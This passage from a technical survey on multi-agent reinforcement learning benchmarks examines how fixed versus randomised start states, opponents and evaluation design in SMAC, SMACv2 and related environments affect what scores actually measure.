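A fixed start gives agents fewer states to learn about, since a policy only has to act well in the states it can reach. In *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Takahagi, Motokawa and Sugawara (2026) use a game in which agents collect objects on a 49 × 25 grid. If all 1,225 cells were free, four agents could start on different cells in more than two trillion ways. They allow only four starting cells, at the corners of a small square, and shuffle the agents among them in each episode,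 which leaves 24 arrangements. The game also scatters 80 objects over the grid, so fixing all four agents' positions would not by itself fix the initial state.

Fixed starts also make scores less noisy. If $G$ is the return of a single episode, its variance has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \mu}\left[\operatorname{Var}(G \mid s_0)\right] + \operatorname{Var}_{s_0 \sim \mu}\left(V^\pi(s_0)\right)$$

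An episode's return varies for two reasons. Episodes that begin in the same state can turn out differently, and the policy does better from some starts than from others. A fixed start removes the second source of variation. Policy X in the first section had an expected return of 20 from one start and 4 from the other. If the two starts are equally likely, this difference alone gives the return a standard deviation of 8 points. If nothing else varied, a researcher would need 64 episodes to bring the standard error of the average down to 1 point, whereas a single episode from a fixed start would give the exact expected return from that start.

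Fixing the start positions reduces the number of states and the noise, so training should take less compute, but this isn't guaranteed. *ARMATA* (2026) trains a neural network that assigns tasks to a team of agents, and compares using the same starting positions for all the samples in a batch with varying them. Performance was very similar, though varied starts gave consistently better results with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. With PPO, varied starts did better on the smaller datasets and fixed starts did better on the larger ones. A single network planned for the whole team, so this is weak evidence about agents that act separately.

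Fixed starts also make failures easier to diagnose. If two versions of an algorithm begin in the same state, a researcher can compare their replays to look for the step at which they diverge. A designer can also choose a start that isolates one difficulty. In one set of tests in *ELIGN* (2022), a team has to spread out over several landmarks. All the agents start at the centre of the world, and the landmarks lie at random points on a circle around them. Every landmark is then equally far from every agent, so the agents cannot use distance to choose between landmarks and have to split up some other way.

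### Why a fixed plan can be enough

The drawback of a fixed start is that agents may be able to succeed without using their observations. Ellis and colleagues, who developed SMACv2, base their criticism of SMAC on the general result that if the initial state and the transitions are both deterministic, at least one optimal joint policy is open-loop. Under such a policy, each agent chooses its actions using only the time step and its own identity.

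To see why, take any joint policy $\pi$, including one that reacts to observations. Over an episode of $H$ steps it produces some sequence of joint actions, or plan, $p = (\mathbf{a}_0, \ldots, \mathbf{a}_{H-1})$. The episode begins in a known state, the first joint action leads to exactly one next state, the second leads to exactly one state after that, and so on. The plan therefore determines every state that the team passes through, and so it also determines the expected return, $G(p)$. A policy that chooses at random, or reacts to noisy observations, may produce different plans in different episodes. Its expected return is then a weighted average:

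$$J(\pi) = \sum_p P_\pi(p)\, G(p) \leq \max_p G(p)$$

An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the team would do at least as well by playing the best plan every time. With a finite number of actions and steps, there are finitely many plans, so a best one exists. Agents that act separately can follow it because each needs only its own list of actions and a count of the steps so far.

The argument holds only if the start is fixed and the transitions are deterministic. The best plan for one start may fail from another. With random transitions, an attack that usually kills an enemy may leave it alive, and agents that can't see this will move on to the next target anyway.

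The result also shows only that a good plan exists. Three agents with ten actions each have $10^{300}$ possible plans for a battle of 100 steps, and observations may help a learning algorithm find a good one. A trained team may well use its observations on a scenario that doesn't require them. But a high score on such a scenario is no evidence that the agents can respond to what they see. It is also no evidence that they can cope with partial observability, because hiding information makes no difference to agents that don't need any.

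### Two agents in five cells

A small example shows how much a fixed start can hide. Two agents, A and B, stand in a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Each makes two moves, choosing left, right or stay each time. A move into a wall has no effect, and the agents may share a cell. They win if they finish with one agent in cell 2 and the other in cell 4.

If A always starts in cell 1 and B in cell 5, the plan "right, stay" for A and "left, stay" for B always wins. If each agent instead starts in a random cell, independently of the other, there are 25 equally likely starts, and the same plan wins from only two of them. One is the original start. In the other, both agents start in cell 3, and A ends in cell 4 and B in cell 2.

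The best open-loop plan does a little better by using the walls. A plays "left, right", which ends in cell 2 from cell 1 or 2. B plays "right, left", which ends in cell 4 from cell 4 or 5. This wins from those four combinations of starting cells. The plan wins from five starts in total, because it also works when A starts in cell 4 and B in cell 2, where both return to where they began.

Agents that see their own cell but not their teammate's can win from 17 starts. A heads for cell 2 unless it starts in cell 5, which is too far away, and B heads for cell 4 unless it starts in cell 1. Agents that see both cells can win from 23. The only starts they can't win from are those with both agents in cell 1 or both in cell 5, because one agent would have to travel three cells in two moves.

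| Policy | Wins from the fixed start | Wins from the 25 random starts |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | Always | 2 (8 per cent) |
| Best open-loop plan | Always | 5 (20 per cent) |
| Each agent sees its own cell | Always | 17 (68 per cent) |
| Each agent sees both cells | Always | 23 (92 per cent) |

All four policies win every episode from the fixed start, so a researcher who tested only that start could not tell them apart.

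Even with random starts, agents may not need to keep looking. In this example, agents that see both cells at the beginning can choose a plan for that start and ignore everything they see afterwards. The same is true of any scenario in which only the start is random and every agent's first observation reveals it. The argument about fixed starts then applies to each possible start separately, so each has its own best plan.

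If an agent's first observation hides part of the initial state, the agent may need later observations to identify it. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2025) studies problems in which the initial state is uncertain but everything after it, including the observations, is deterministic. For instance, a robot might not know whether a door is open until it gets close enough to check. Later observations let an agent rule out some of the possible starts, and it may need to change its route as a result. In a team, each agent also has to allow for what its teammates may have seen. The paper points out that the number of joint histories can therefore still grow exponentially, despite the deterministic dynamics.

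Another way to find weaknesses that a fixed start can miss is to search for starts from which a trained team fails. Gross and colleagues do this with random sampling and with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the starting positions and keeps the changes that lower the team's return. Simulating every candidate takes a lot of computation, so they add a quick filter called DisQ. Agents that share a reward should predict similar returns. If one agent's Q-values predict a return of 100 from some start and its teammate's predict 20, DisQ selects that start for testing.

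In most configurations that Gross and colleagues tried across four environments, adding the filter exposed more failures than either search method alone. DisQ works only for agents that learn Q-values, and it checks for disagreement only at the first step, so it misses failures that develop later in the episode.

### Open-loop policies on SMAC

SMAC battles are not fully deterministic, since the enemy's behaviour and the wait between shots vary, so the theorem doesn't show that a fixed plan can win them. Ellis and colleagues tested whether one could by training closed-loop and open-loop versions of MAPPO and QMIX for 10 million steps, with three training runs each. The closed-loop agents received the usual SMAC observations plus the time step, while the open-loop agents received only the time step and their own identity. Both versions had access to the central state during training, as usual.

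The open-loop agents had one other source of information, SMAC's mask of the actions currently available to each agent. An attack on a particular enemy is available only when that enemy is in range. Ellis and colleagues left this mask in place for both versions. An agent that prefers first to attack enemy 3 and second to move right will therefore move right until enemy 3 is in range and then attack, which is a simple reaction to its surroundings. The win rates probably overstate what a strictly fixed sequence of actions could achieve.

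The table summarises the results. Ellis and colleagues trained open-loop QMIX only on scenarios that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved. The 8m_vs_9m scenario, in which eight Marines face nine, was not among the 14 scenarios in the 2019 results.

| Scenario | Open-loop MAPPO | Open-loop QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane | Indistinguishable from closed-loop | No result reported |
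| 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m | Won many battles, but far fewer than closed-loop | Did well, but closed-loop did much better |
| MMM2 | No result reported | Did well |
| 2c_vs_64zg | Did not learn | Did well |
| 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor | No good policy | No good policy |

The 2019 study graded three of the four scenarios in the first row easy and the fourth, bane_vs_bane, hard. A high win rate on these scenarios is not evidence that agents are responding to the battle, because MAPPO did equally well without seeing it. An algorithm could still beat another on them by learning faster or exploring better, but that would not show that it copes better with partial observability.

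One algorithm's failure in the open-loop setting does not prove that a team needs the usual observations to win a scenario. On 2c_vs_64zg, open-loop MAPPO learned nothing, while closed-loop MAPPO learned the scenario successfully. But open-loop QMIX did well, so the two Colossi could beat the 64 Zerglings without those observations, and MAPPO had failed to learn how.

The four scenarios in the last row may require agents to react to what they see, or they may be so difficult that neither algorithm found an open-loop plan that works. There is also less evidence for QMIX than for MAPPO, because the published learning curves show open-loop QMIX on only one of the four, 3s5z_vs_3s6z. The curves don't include 3s_vs_5z, the kiting scenario, for either algorithm.

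Overall, the open-loop policies did significantly worse than the closed-loop ones, so the experiments don't show that agents can generally win SMAC without observing the battle. Even some of the successes were modest: on 27m_vs_30m, neither version of MAPPO reached an average win rate of 60 per cent during training. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that many SMAC scenarios don't test whether agents can adapt to events, and that the extent of this problem varies by scenario.

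The choice of scenarios therefore affects both which algorithm performs best and what kind of ability the comparison measures. A study limited to 2s3z, 3s5z and 1c3s5z would include only scenarios where observations made no measurable difference to MAPPO. This objection applies less to Jo and colleagues' comparison of S2Q with QMIX, because its six scenarios include all four on which the open-loop policies failed.

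Some newer environments have a more extreme version of the problem. In MaBrax, several agents each control part of a simulated robot's body. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* reports that agents with no observations, not even the time step, still earned non-trivial returns on a range of MaBrax configurations. Without a memory that lets it count steps, such an agent can only repeat one action or choose actions at random with fixed probabilities.

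Ellis and colleagues responded to their SMAC results by randomising the teams and start positions in SMACv2. Open-loop MAPPO learned no good policy on any SMACv2 scenario (see "Randomising starts, teams and opponents"). The open-loop test withholds all observations, so it can't show which information matters. "Testing what a scenario requires of the agents" covers more selective tests of observations and memory.

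### How starts affect what agents learn

Start positions can affect which strategy agents learn, as well as which strategies could succeed. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a grid version of Stag Hunt, a problem from game theory. Two agents move around a 5 × 5 grid that contains a stag and two plants. If both agents reach the stag together, each earns 25. An agent that reaches a plant earns 2, and an agent that reaches the stag alone loses 1. The episode ends when both agents have received a reward.

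Hunting together earns a much larger reward than foraging for plants, but foraging is safer for an agent that can't rely on its partner. Each agent has its own reward, so the game is not a Dec-POMDP, and a team with a shared reward might behave differently. Both agents see the whole grid.

Yasir and colleagues built eight versions of the game by combining three choices: the agents start in the two upper corners or in random cells, the stag starts in the centre or in a random cell, and the stag moves towards the nearest agent or at random. In all eight versions, the plants appear in new random cells at the start of each episode, so no version has a fixed initial state. They trained IPPO five times on each version, for 4 million steps per run.

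| Agents' start | Stag's start | Stag follows nearest agent | Stag moves at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Mostly hunting | Foraging |
| Random | Fixed | Mostly hunting | Foraging |
| Fixed | Random | Mostly hunting | Mostly hunting |
| Random | Random | Mostly hunting | Foraging |

The agents' start positions changed the main strategy in only one of four comparisons. When the stag's start and movement were both random, agents that began in the corners mostly learned to hunt together, while agents that began in random cells learned to forage. The stag's movement made a difference in three of four comparisons, and Yasir and colleagues attribute the foraging mainly to the stag's movement rather than to the start positions.

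They also conclude more generally that agents fall back on foraging as an environment becomes more complex, meaning that it has more random elements. The results in the table don't fully fit this conclusion, because agents foraged in the version where only the stag's movement was random but mostly hunted in two versions with two random elements. With five training runs per version, it is hard to know how much weight to give a single exception.

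In a further experiment, Yasir and colleagues took the three versions that had led to foraging and removed the reward for plants during the first half of training. After they restored it, the agents still hunted often enough to earn far more than foragers. When only the stag's movement was random, two agents trained this way earned about 15 each per episode, compared with about 2 each for foragers. When the agents' start positions were also random, the figure was about 11. The random starts may have made hunting harder, but the two figures also come from separately trained policies.

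The study also shows that a fixed start doesn't necessarily make training more consistent. Yasir and colleagues trained a single PPO policy to control both agents, and even in the version with the most fixed elements, different runs converged on very different strategies. Fixing the start removes one source of variation between episodes, but training runs still begin from different network weights and explore differently. A fixed start therefore doesn't justify doing fewer training runs.

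### When a fixed start is justified

A fixed start is the right choice when the claim is about performance from that start. If warehouse robots begin every shift at the same charging points, evaluating them from random positions would measure performance from starts they never have, although their delivery orders should still vary. A fixed start is also fine for checking that code works, or for studying a single skill such as kiting. It becomes a problem when researchers train and test on one start and then make claims about how well the agents adapt.

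The problem is less serious if the agents have never trained on the start positions used in the test. *MARL-BattleGrounds* includes eight such positions, modelled on chess endgame puzzles. Each is an exact snapshot of a battle in progress, in which one team is close to defeat and has 5 to 10 time steps to beat a scripted opponent. Each uses an arena that appears nowhere else in the benchmark, and the rules for official results forbid using these positions to train or select policies.

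In the sixth position, a team with three living members trails 17 to 19, and the first team to reach 20 points wins. Each kill is worth one point, so the team has to kill all three living enemies without losing anyone. Its Hunter traps one enemy, and the others must leave it alone because any damage would free it. The team's healer has one point of health left but spends every turn healing the Hunter, who acts as bait for the enemy Warrior. The Mage kills the other two enemies, including the trapped one, and finishes off the Warrior when it charges.

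The benchmark's developers have a winning sequence of moves for every position, which they replay step by step against the live opponent to check that it still works. For four of the positions, they also checked that changing one key move changes the outcome. Because each position has a verified solution, a loss means that the team missed an available win. In an ordinary scenario where every algorithm has a win rate of zero, a researcher may not know whether any policy could have won.

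No system has done well on these positions so far. *MARL-BattleGrounds* reports results for six trained baselines and three scripted controllers, which each played every position 256 times. Together they won 23 of the 18,432 games, and all 23 wins came in the first three positions. No system won significantly more often than a player that chose legal actions at random, so the results can't be used to rank the nine systems.

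Playing each position 256 times also provides less evidence than it appears to. The game engine and the scripted opponents are deterministic, so games from the same position differ only through randomness in the policy being tested. The three scripted controllers and one of the trained baselines drew all 256 of their games in the first position. For a controller that always makes the same choice in the same situation, those 256 draws are the same game repeated.

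The developers intend each position to test particular skills, such as predicting an opponent's moves or timing the team's strongest abilities. If a policy won from a position more often than chance would explain, that would be good evidence that it could combine the skills required there. A loss is harder to interpret, because each winning line needs four to eight of the ten skills on the developers' list. In five of the eight positions, nearly all the losses came within two time steps, usually because the enemy killed a weak teammate immediately. Those games provide little evidence about skills the team would have needed later.

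Even a convincing win would support a claim about only one position. To show that a team can use bait in general, a researcher would need many positions that call for it, with different arenas, opponents and amounts of health. The evidence would also be much weaker if the team had trained on the position. The winning sequences of actions are three to eight time steps long, and with a deterministic engine and opponent, agents that had memorised one could win every time without observing the battle.

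## Randomising starts, teams and opponents

Agents can't win by replaying a memorised sequence of actions if the battle changes every time. Ellis and colleagues therefore built SMACv2 to create new armies and start positions by algorithm for each episode, a technique called procedural generation.

### How SMACv2 draws a battle

SMACv2 has 15 scenarios. Each fixes the sizes of the two armies (5 against 5, 10 against 10, 20 against 20, 10 against 11 or 20 against 23). Each also fixes their race, because StarCraft II doesn't allow units of different races on the same team.

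The environment first draws the allied units from three types, with these probabilities:

| Race | 45 per cent | 45 per cent | 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | Stalker | Zealot | Colossus |
| Terran | Marine | Marauder | Medivac |
| Zerg | Zergling | Hydralisk | Baneling |

The units in the last column are rare because they cause problems in large numbers. Colossi are so powerful that a battle with many of them depends mostly on which side uses them better. Medivacs can't attack. Banelings blow themselves up, and in battles with many of them, agents learned to hide in the corners and wait for the enemy's Banelings to explode, which would win them the battle by default.

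If the armies are the same size, the enemy gets the same mix of units as the allies. If the enemy army is larger, the environment draws the extra units with the same probabilities.

There are two kinds of start position. In a "reflect" start, allied units appear at random points on one side of the map, and enemies appear at the mirror-image points on the opposite side. In a "surround" start, allies appear in the centre, with enemies along the four diagonals around them.

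SMACv2 also changes how far units can see and shoot, though these distances don't vary between episodes. SMAC gives every unit the same ranges, so a Zealot can choose to attack from a distance but then has to walk up to its target. SMACv2 uses each unit type's true ranges from the game, except that it sets a minimum attack range of two because the true ranges of close-combat units made attacking too difficult.

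The probabilities determine which situations a score reflects. If the draws are independent, 59 per cent of five-unit Protoss teams have no Colossus ($0.9^5$), 33 per cent have one, and 8 per cent have two or more. Ellis and colleagues evaluated their policies on 20 episodes at a time, so a typical evaluation included only one or two battles with several Colossi, and the average win rate is very weak evidence of how a team handles them. A 20-unit team, by contrast, has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one Colossus.

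### The 2023 experiments

Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX, MAPPO, IPPO and QPLEX on SMACv2 for 10 million steps, with three training runs each. Win rates were similar across the scenarios with equal armies, and larger armies didn't make the battles harder. When the enemy had extra units, win rates were very low, especially when 20 units faced 23. All the algorithms performed worst in the Zerg scenarios.

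QMIX generally did better than MAPPO, and by a wide margin on two Protoss scenarios (20 against 20 and 10 against 11). On the other scenarios their final results were similar, though QMIX learned faster. A longer experiment might have ranked them differently, because MAPPO was still improving at 10 million steps on several scenarios. IPPO did almost exactly as well as MAPPO, so access to the central state during training seems to have helped MAPPO very little.

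These scores are three years old and come from only three runs per algorithm, so they are a poor guide to what a current algorithm should achieve. The open-loop policy's failure is a more durable result, because the policy failed on every scenario, including those that QMIX and MAPPO often won. As on SMAC, one algorithm's failure doesn't prove that no fixed plan would work, but such a consistent failure is strong evidence that agents have to observe the battle.

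It doesn't show that the agents need information only a teammate has. Ellis and colleagues built a separate version of SMACv2 to test that (see "Testing what a scenario requires of the agents").

#### Which kind of randomness matters

Ellis and colleagues removed SMACv2's changes one at a time to find out what made the benchmark difficult. They used the scenarios with five units on each side and trained only MAPPO, again with three runs.

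| Change to SMACv2 | Effect on MAPPO |
|---|---|
| Fixed start positions | Win rate close to 100 per cent |
| Reflect starts only, or surround starts only | Similar win rates, and combining the two adds no difficulty |
| One unit type instead of three | Much easier with the easiest type for each race |
| SMAC's fixed sight and attack ranges | Slightly easier |

Start positions matter a great deal. MAPPO won almost every battle when they were fixed, so random teams alone added little difficulty. Combining reflect and surround starts probably adds no difficulty, because agents can tell the two apart from the initial positions.

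The result for unit types is harder to interpret, because removing variety also changed the kind of battle. Teams of only Zealots or only Zerglings did better than teams of a single ranged unit type. Ellis and colleagues watched the episodes and found that the enemy tends to chase allied units aggressively, which lets the allies lure it out of position. Close-combat units can exploit this more easily. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fighting an easier battle rather than from having less to learn.

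Training a specialist policy on each kind of team would separate the two effects. Suppose the specialists win 90 per cent of battles on average, each with its own kind of team, and a single policy trained on the whole mixture wins 60 per cent of the same battles. Since the battles are the same, the 30-point difference comes from training one policy on every kind of team. The same comparison would help with start positions, because a fixed arrangement may also be easier than the average random one.

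### Randomising the original scenarios

SMACv2 replaces SMAC's scenarios with new ones, so if an algorithm does worse on SMACv2, we can't tell how much of the drop is due to randomness. In *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability*, Phan, Ritz and colleagues (2023) present MessySMAC, a benchmark that keeps SMAC's original scenarios but has the agents take $K$ random steps before the episode officially begins. It also makes observations unreliable by reversing the sign of the measured values with probability $\phi$.

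They set $K$ to 10 and $\phi$ to 15 per cent, and trained each algorithm for 2 million steps on six scenarios, with 20 runs. Their own algorithm, AERIAL, modifies QMIX by giving its mixing network the agents' memories instead of the true state during training.

The changes altered the ranking of the algorithms. MAPPO won more battles than AERIAL on the original versions of 2c_vs_64zg (90 per cent to 52) and 3s5z_vs_3s6z (21 per cent to 18). On MessySMAC, AERIAL did best on all six scenarios, including 2c_vs_64zg, the only one on which MAPPO made notable progress.

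It isn't clear how much of this is due to the random starts. Phan and colleagues also varied $K$ on its own, and every algorithm's win rate fell as $K$ rose, but they kept the observation noise at 15 per cent throughout. The random steps put the team at a disadvantage, because the enemy can attack while the agents are moving at random. A larger $K$ therefore makes the starts both more varied and worse for the team. One way to separate the two effects would be to record the state after one random opening, train on that state alone, and repeat this for several openings. If those policies did well, the main problem would be the variety of starts, and if they did badly, it would be the disadvantage.

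### New starts from a familiar distribution

Ellis and colleagues say SMACv2 requires agents to generalise to unseen settings. This is true of individual battles, since a particular set of random positions will hardly ever recur. But training and testing use the same probabilities, so a good score shows that a policy covers the distribution it trained on but is no evidence that it would transfer to another.

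The formula for expected return from the first section makes the difference clear. If a trained policy $\pi$ moves from the start distribution $\mu$ to a different one, $\mu'$, and nothing else changes, its expected return changes by

$$J_{\mu'}(\pi) - J_\mu(\pi) = \sum_{s \in S}\left(\mu'(s) - \mu(s)\right)V^\pi(s)$$

If $\mu'$ only makes some familiar starts more common, such as those with Colossi in SMACv2, a researcher who knows how the policy does from each kind of start can calculate the new average. But if $\mu'$ includes starts that never occurred under $\mu$, the SMACv2 score contains no information about $V^\pi$ from those starts, and the researcher has to test the policy on them.

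Some benchmarks hold variants back for testing. *MARL-BattleGrounds*, for example, has five test-only maps. *POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2025), in which agents find paths across a grid, reports performance on random maps and mazes separately from performance on maps of an unfamiliar kind. An average of the two could hide a complete failure on the unfamiliar maps.

Held-out variants also differ in how far they are from the training variants. In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) varied motor strength, target speed and wind for MaBrax's simulated robots. The four training conditions had target speeds between 0.8 and 1.2, while the three test conditions had 0.6, 1.1 and 1.4. Every test condition falls outside the training range in at least one respect, so the agents have to extrapolate, which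 is harder than handling a new combination of familiar values. But several things change at once, so you couldn't tell from a failure which change caused it.

Agents that train together in Overcooked often do badly with new partners, and narrow coverage of states in training can make this look like a failure to cooperate. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler and colleagues, 2025) attributes these failures largely to poor state coverage. Two agents that always play together see only the states that their own habits produce, and a new partner takes them into states they have never practised. When Gessler and colleagues added states of this kind to training, agents from separate training runs worked together successfully in the original game. The paper concludes that the original Overcooked is therefore unsuitable for testing coordination with new partners. A researcher who sees a team fail with a new partner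 should rule out poor state coverage before blaming conventions that the original partners developed together.

### The opponent is also a fixed condition

SMACv2 varies the armies but not how the enemy fights. Samvelyan and colleagues said that StarCraft's built-in AI controls the enemy in SMAC at the "very difficult" level. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) doubted this in *SMAClite* because the enemy's behaviour looked very simple.

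They tested it on MMM2, 2c_vs_64zg and corridor. They fixed the random seed, had the allied agents act at random, and ran the battles with the AI at different difficulty levels. The enemy units behaved identically each time, and the rewards matched to at least ten decimal places. Removing the AI player from the game also changed nothing.

Michalski and colleagues concluded that the AI never gives the enemy orders. Each scenario's map file contains a single command, which tells the enemy units to move towards a set point, usually where the allies start, and attack anything they meet. The game chooses their targets automatically, so the units still react to whoever is nearby, but the command never changes. The direct evidence covers three scenarios, but the finding means that a high win rate on SMAC shows that a team can beat enemies following one simple command, and the label "very difficult"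 is no reason to give the result more weight.

A fixed enemy has the same drawback as a fixed start, because agents can learn a trick that works only against that enemy. For example, the agents in SMACv2 lured the enemy out of position, which works because the enemy always chases them.

SMAC-HARD (Deng and colleagues, 2024) lets researchers vary the opponent by editing its scripts, choosing among several scripts at random, or having learning agents play both sides. It also tests agents against scripts they haven't faced in training, and Deng and colleagues found that policies transferred poorly to them. Some scenarios remain easy even with mixed scripts, since MAPPO reached the ceiling on half of the scenarios in the *MARPO* comparison.

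#### Familiar and unfamiliar opponents

Kim and colleagues tested how changing the opponent affects win rates in SMAX, a fast recreation of SMAC. After training against SMAX's default opponent, MAPPO and QMIX beat it in nearly every battle, but their win rates collapsed when the opponent's strategy changed.

To train against a variety of opponents, Kim and colleagues built 63 enemy strategies from a few simple choices. An enemy that shoots can attack the closest unit, the weakest unit or a random one, and it can stick with a target or switch. It can move towards the centre, towards the allies or at random, and there are three further rules for choosing a target. These options give $3 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 = 54$ strategies, and enemies that never shoot add another nine. Combining the 63 strategies with three starting distances between the teams gives 189 configurations.

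The experiments used five scenarios, including 5m_vs_6m, with eight training runs per scenario and 10 million steps per run. In the smallest experiment, the agents trained on three configurations, and the test included three others. In the two larger experiments, they trained on 10 and 30 configurations, and the tests included 5 and 10 others, respectively. The table gives average win rates.

| Algorithm | 3 seen | 3 unseen | 10 seen | 5 unseen | 30 seen | 10 unseen |
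|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7 | 66.5 | 53.7 | 19.7 | 53.5 | 17.2 |
| MAPPO with context | 83.3 | 75.2 | 56.4 | 27.0 | 53.6 | 18.2 |
| QMIX | 63.7 | 61.5 | 58.3 | 16.8 | 52.2 | 23.4 |
| SHAQ | 2.5 | 1.8 | 22.0 | 15.0 | 33.3 | 24.6 |
| LEICA | 94.9 | 89.4 | 76.1 | 55.1 | 63.5 | 33.9 |

"MAPPO with context" also estimates the current conditions from an agent's recent observations and actions. SHAQ learns a joint value function, as QMIX does, but divides credit using the Shapley value from game theory. LEICA, the method Kim and colleagues propose, builds on MAPPO and gives agents extra reward for actions likely to influence how the opponent responds later.

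LEICA led on both seen and unseen configurations in all three experiments, but the ranking of the other algorithms differed between the two. With 30 training configurations, MAPPO beat SHAQ by 20 points on seen configurations but lost to it by 7 on unseen ones. Both results are correct, but a paper that reported only one would recommend a different algorithm depending on which it chose.

The gap between the seen and unseen columns may overstate how much an unfamiliar opponent hurts performance, because the unseen configurations might be harder even for a team that had trained on them. In the largest experiment, five of the 30 training configurations have enemies that never shoot, while none of the 10 unseen ones do. The teams also start at the shortest distance in six of the 10 unseen configurations but only eight of the 30 seen ones.

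By a rough calculation, if MAPPO won every battle against the harmless enemies, its average on the other 25 configurations would be about 44 per cent, and the gap would shrink from 36 points to 27. That is still a large gap, but part of the original 36 points may have nothing to do with unfamiliarity. In the smallest experiment, where every enemy shoots and the starting distance never changes, MAPPO's gap was only 9 points. Training separate policies on the unseen configurations would show how hard those configurations are in themselves.

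"Unseen" opponents can also be similar to the training ones. In the largest experiment, one training opponent and one test opponent differ only in whether the enemy moves towards the centre or towards the allies. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the test as covering new configurations within a defined set.

They also found that making the opponent more random can make it easier to beat. When they replaced 40 per cent of the enemy's actions with random ones in the middle-sized experiment, MAPPO won 96 per cent of battles on the seen configurations and LEICA's lead fell to less than a percentage point. The enemy was then too weak for the test to distinguish the two methods.

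#### Opponents that have learned to fight

Trained opponents can add variety beyond hand-written strategies. *SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) extended SMAC-HARD with opponents trained by VDN, QMIX and the related algorithm QTRAN. Its method trains agents from a goal written in formal logic. One version summarises the opponent's behaviour and adapts to it, and another uses a single policy against every opponent.

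The table shows median win rates on three small scenarios.

| Scenario | Adapts, seen | Adapts, unseen | Single policy, seen | Single policy, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 99 | 89 | 96 | 87 |
| 2s3z | 98 | 98 | 98 | 92 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 100 | 86 | 98 | 87 |

Rafieioskouei and colleagues emphasise SLICR's comparison with LIAM, an earlier method for modelling opponents. On 3s_vs_3z, LIAM rarely beat the unseen opponents, while SLICR won up to about 90 per cent of the time. But the single-policy version of SLICR, which has no summary of the opponent, did just as well on that scenario, so most of SLICR's lead over LIAM there probably comes from something other than adapting to the opponent. Varied opponents let a method adapt, but researchers need a non-adaptive control like this one to find out whether adapting helps.

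### Comparing algorithms on the same battles

Randomising the conditions adds noise to the comparison between algorithms, because one may draw easier battles than another in evaluation. Researchers can remove some of that noise by drawing one list of battles and evaluating every algorithm on it.

Suppose both algorithms play $n$ battles, and let $G_A$ and $G_B$ be their results in one battle. The variance of the average difference between them is

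$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{D}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G_A) + \operatorname{Var}(G_B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(G_A, G_B)}{n}$$

The covariance is zero if each algorithm plays separate random battles. If both play the same list, they tend to do well in the easy battles and badly in the hard ones, so the covariance is usually positive and the comparison becomes more precise.

For example, suppose half the starts are easy and half are hard. Algorithm A wins 90 per cent of the easy battles and 30 per cent of the hard ones, while B wins 80 and 20 per cent. If each algorithm plays 100 battles from separately drawn starts, the standard error of the difference in win rates is 7.0 percentage points. If they share the same 100 starts, and chance events within the battles are independent, it is 5.6 points. Matching that with separately drawn starts would take about 58 per cent more battles.

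Using the same seed across conditions helps most when little else is random. Michalski and colleagues used the same seed for every difficulty level of the AI, so they could detect that the level made no difference at all. With different seeds, the rewards would have varied a little by chance, and the researchers would have needed many battles to show that any difference was small.

A few details can undo the benefit:

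- The same seed doesn't guarantee the same start if the agents' random choices use the same stream of random numbers. Saving the starts themselves (unit types, positions and the opponent's strategy) is safer than saving one seed for the whole evaluation.
- As with scenarios, researchers need one list for tuning and another for the final test.
- Training more policies doesn't correct for an odd list, because every policy plays the same battles. The list has to be long enough to represent the distribution.

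A shared list also does not reduce the variation between training runs. Giving two algorithms the same training seeds does not make their runs matched pairs, because the algorithms learn differently from the first update. Kim and colleagues treated their runs as unpaired for this reason.

#### Results by type of start

The average over random battles can hide a large difference between types of start. The numbers below are invented, but the shares are roughly those of a five-unit Protoss scenario in which reflect and surround starts are equally common.

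| Start | Share of battles | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect, no Colossus | 30% | 80 | 70 |
| Reflect, at least one Colossus | 20% | 50 | 55 |
| Surround, no Colossus | 30% | 75 | 50 |
| Surround, at least one Colossus | 20% | 20 | 45 |
| Weighted average | 100% | 60.5 | 56.0 |

A has the higher average, but B wins more often in battles with a Colossus. If Colossi appeared in 80 per cent of battles and the win rates in each row stayed the same, B would average 52 per cent and A 43.5 per cent. Readers can use the table to work out the averages for any other mixture.

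Such a table shows how one policy performs on different starts, whereas Ellis and colleagues trained separate policies on reflect and surround starts. A policy trained on the mixture might do better on one type of start by doing worse on the other, and training on each type separately would not reveal that.

Breaking down the results takes more episodes. SMAC's usual 32 would leave only six or seven battles in each of the smaller groups. For a policy that wins half of them, the standard error of the win rate would be about 20 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 100 battles per group. Researchers can play the same number of battles in every group and then weight the groups by their true shares in the average, so that rare starts get enough battles without counting for too much.

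They should also choose the groups, like the scenarios, before they see the results.

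## Testing what a scenario requires of the agents

Two scenarios can be equally random and still demand different abilities. Quick reactions may be enough in one battle, while another requires agents to remember earlier steps or use information that only a teammate has. Win rates don't distinguish these cases, so researchers add controls in which they remove the agents' observations or memory and see what changes.

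Researchers can hide information from a trained policy to see what that policy relies on, or train a new policy without the information to see how well agents can perform without it. The results may differ, because agents often use information they don't need.

### Predicting value with features hidden

The open-loop experiments withheld all observations at once. Ellis and colleagues followed them with a masking test that can show which observations matter. They trained QMIX three times on each scenario and recorded about 12,000 battles with each trained team. They trained a second network to predict the team's value estimates for the same battles, with some features of its input set to zero. If it predicts almost as well without the enemies' health, the estimates barely depend on that feature. With every feature hidden, the network can base its predictions on little more than the number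 of steps elapsed.

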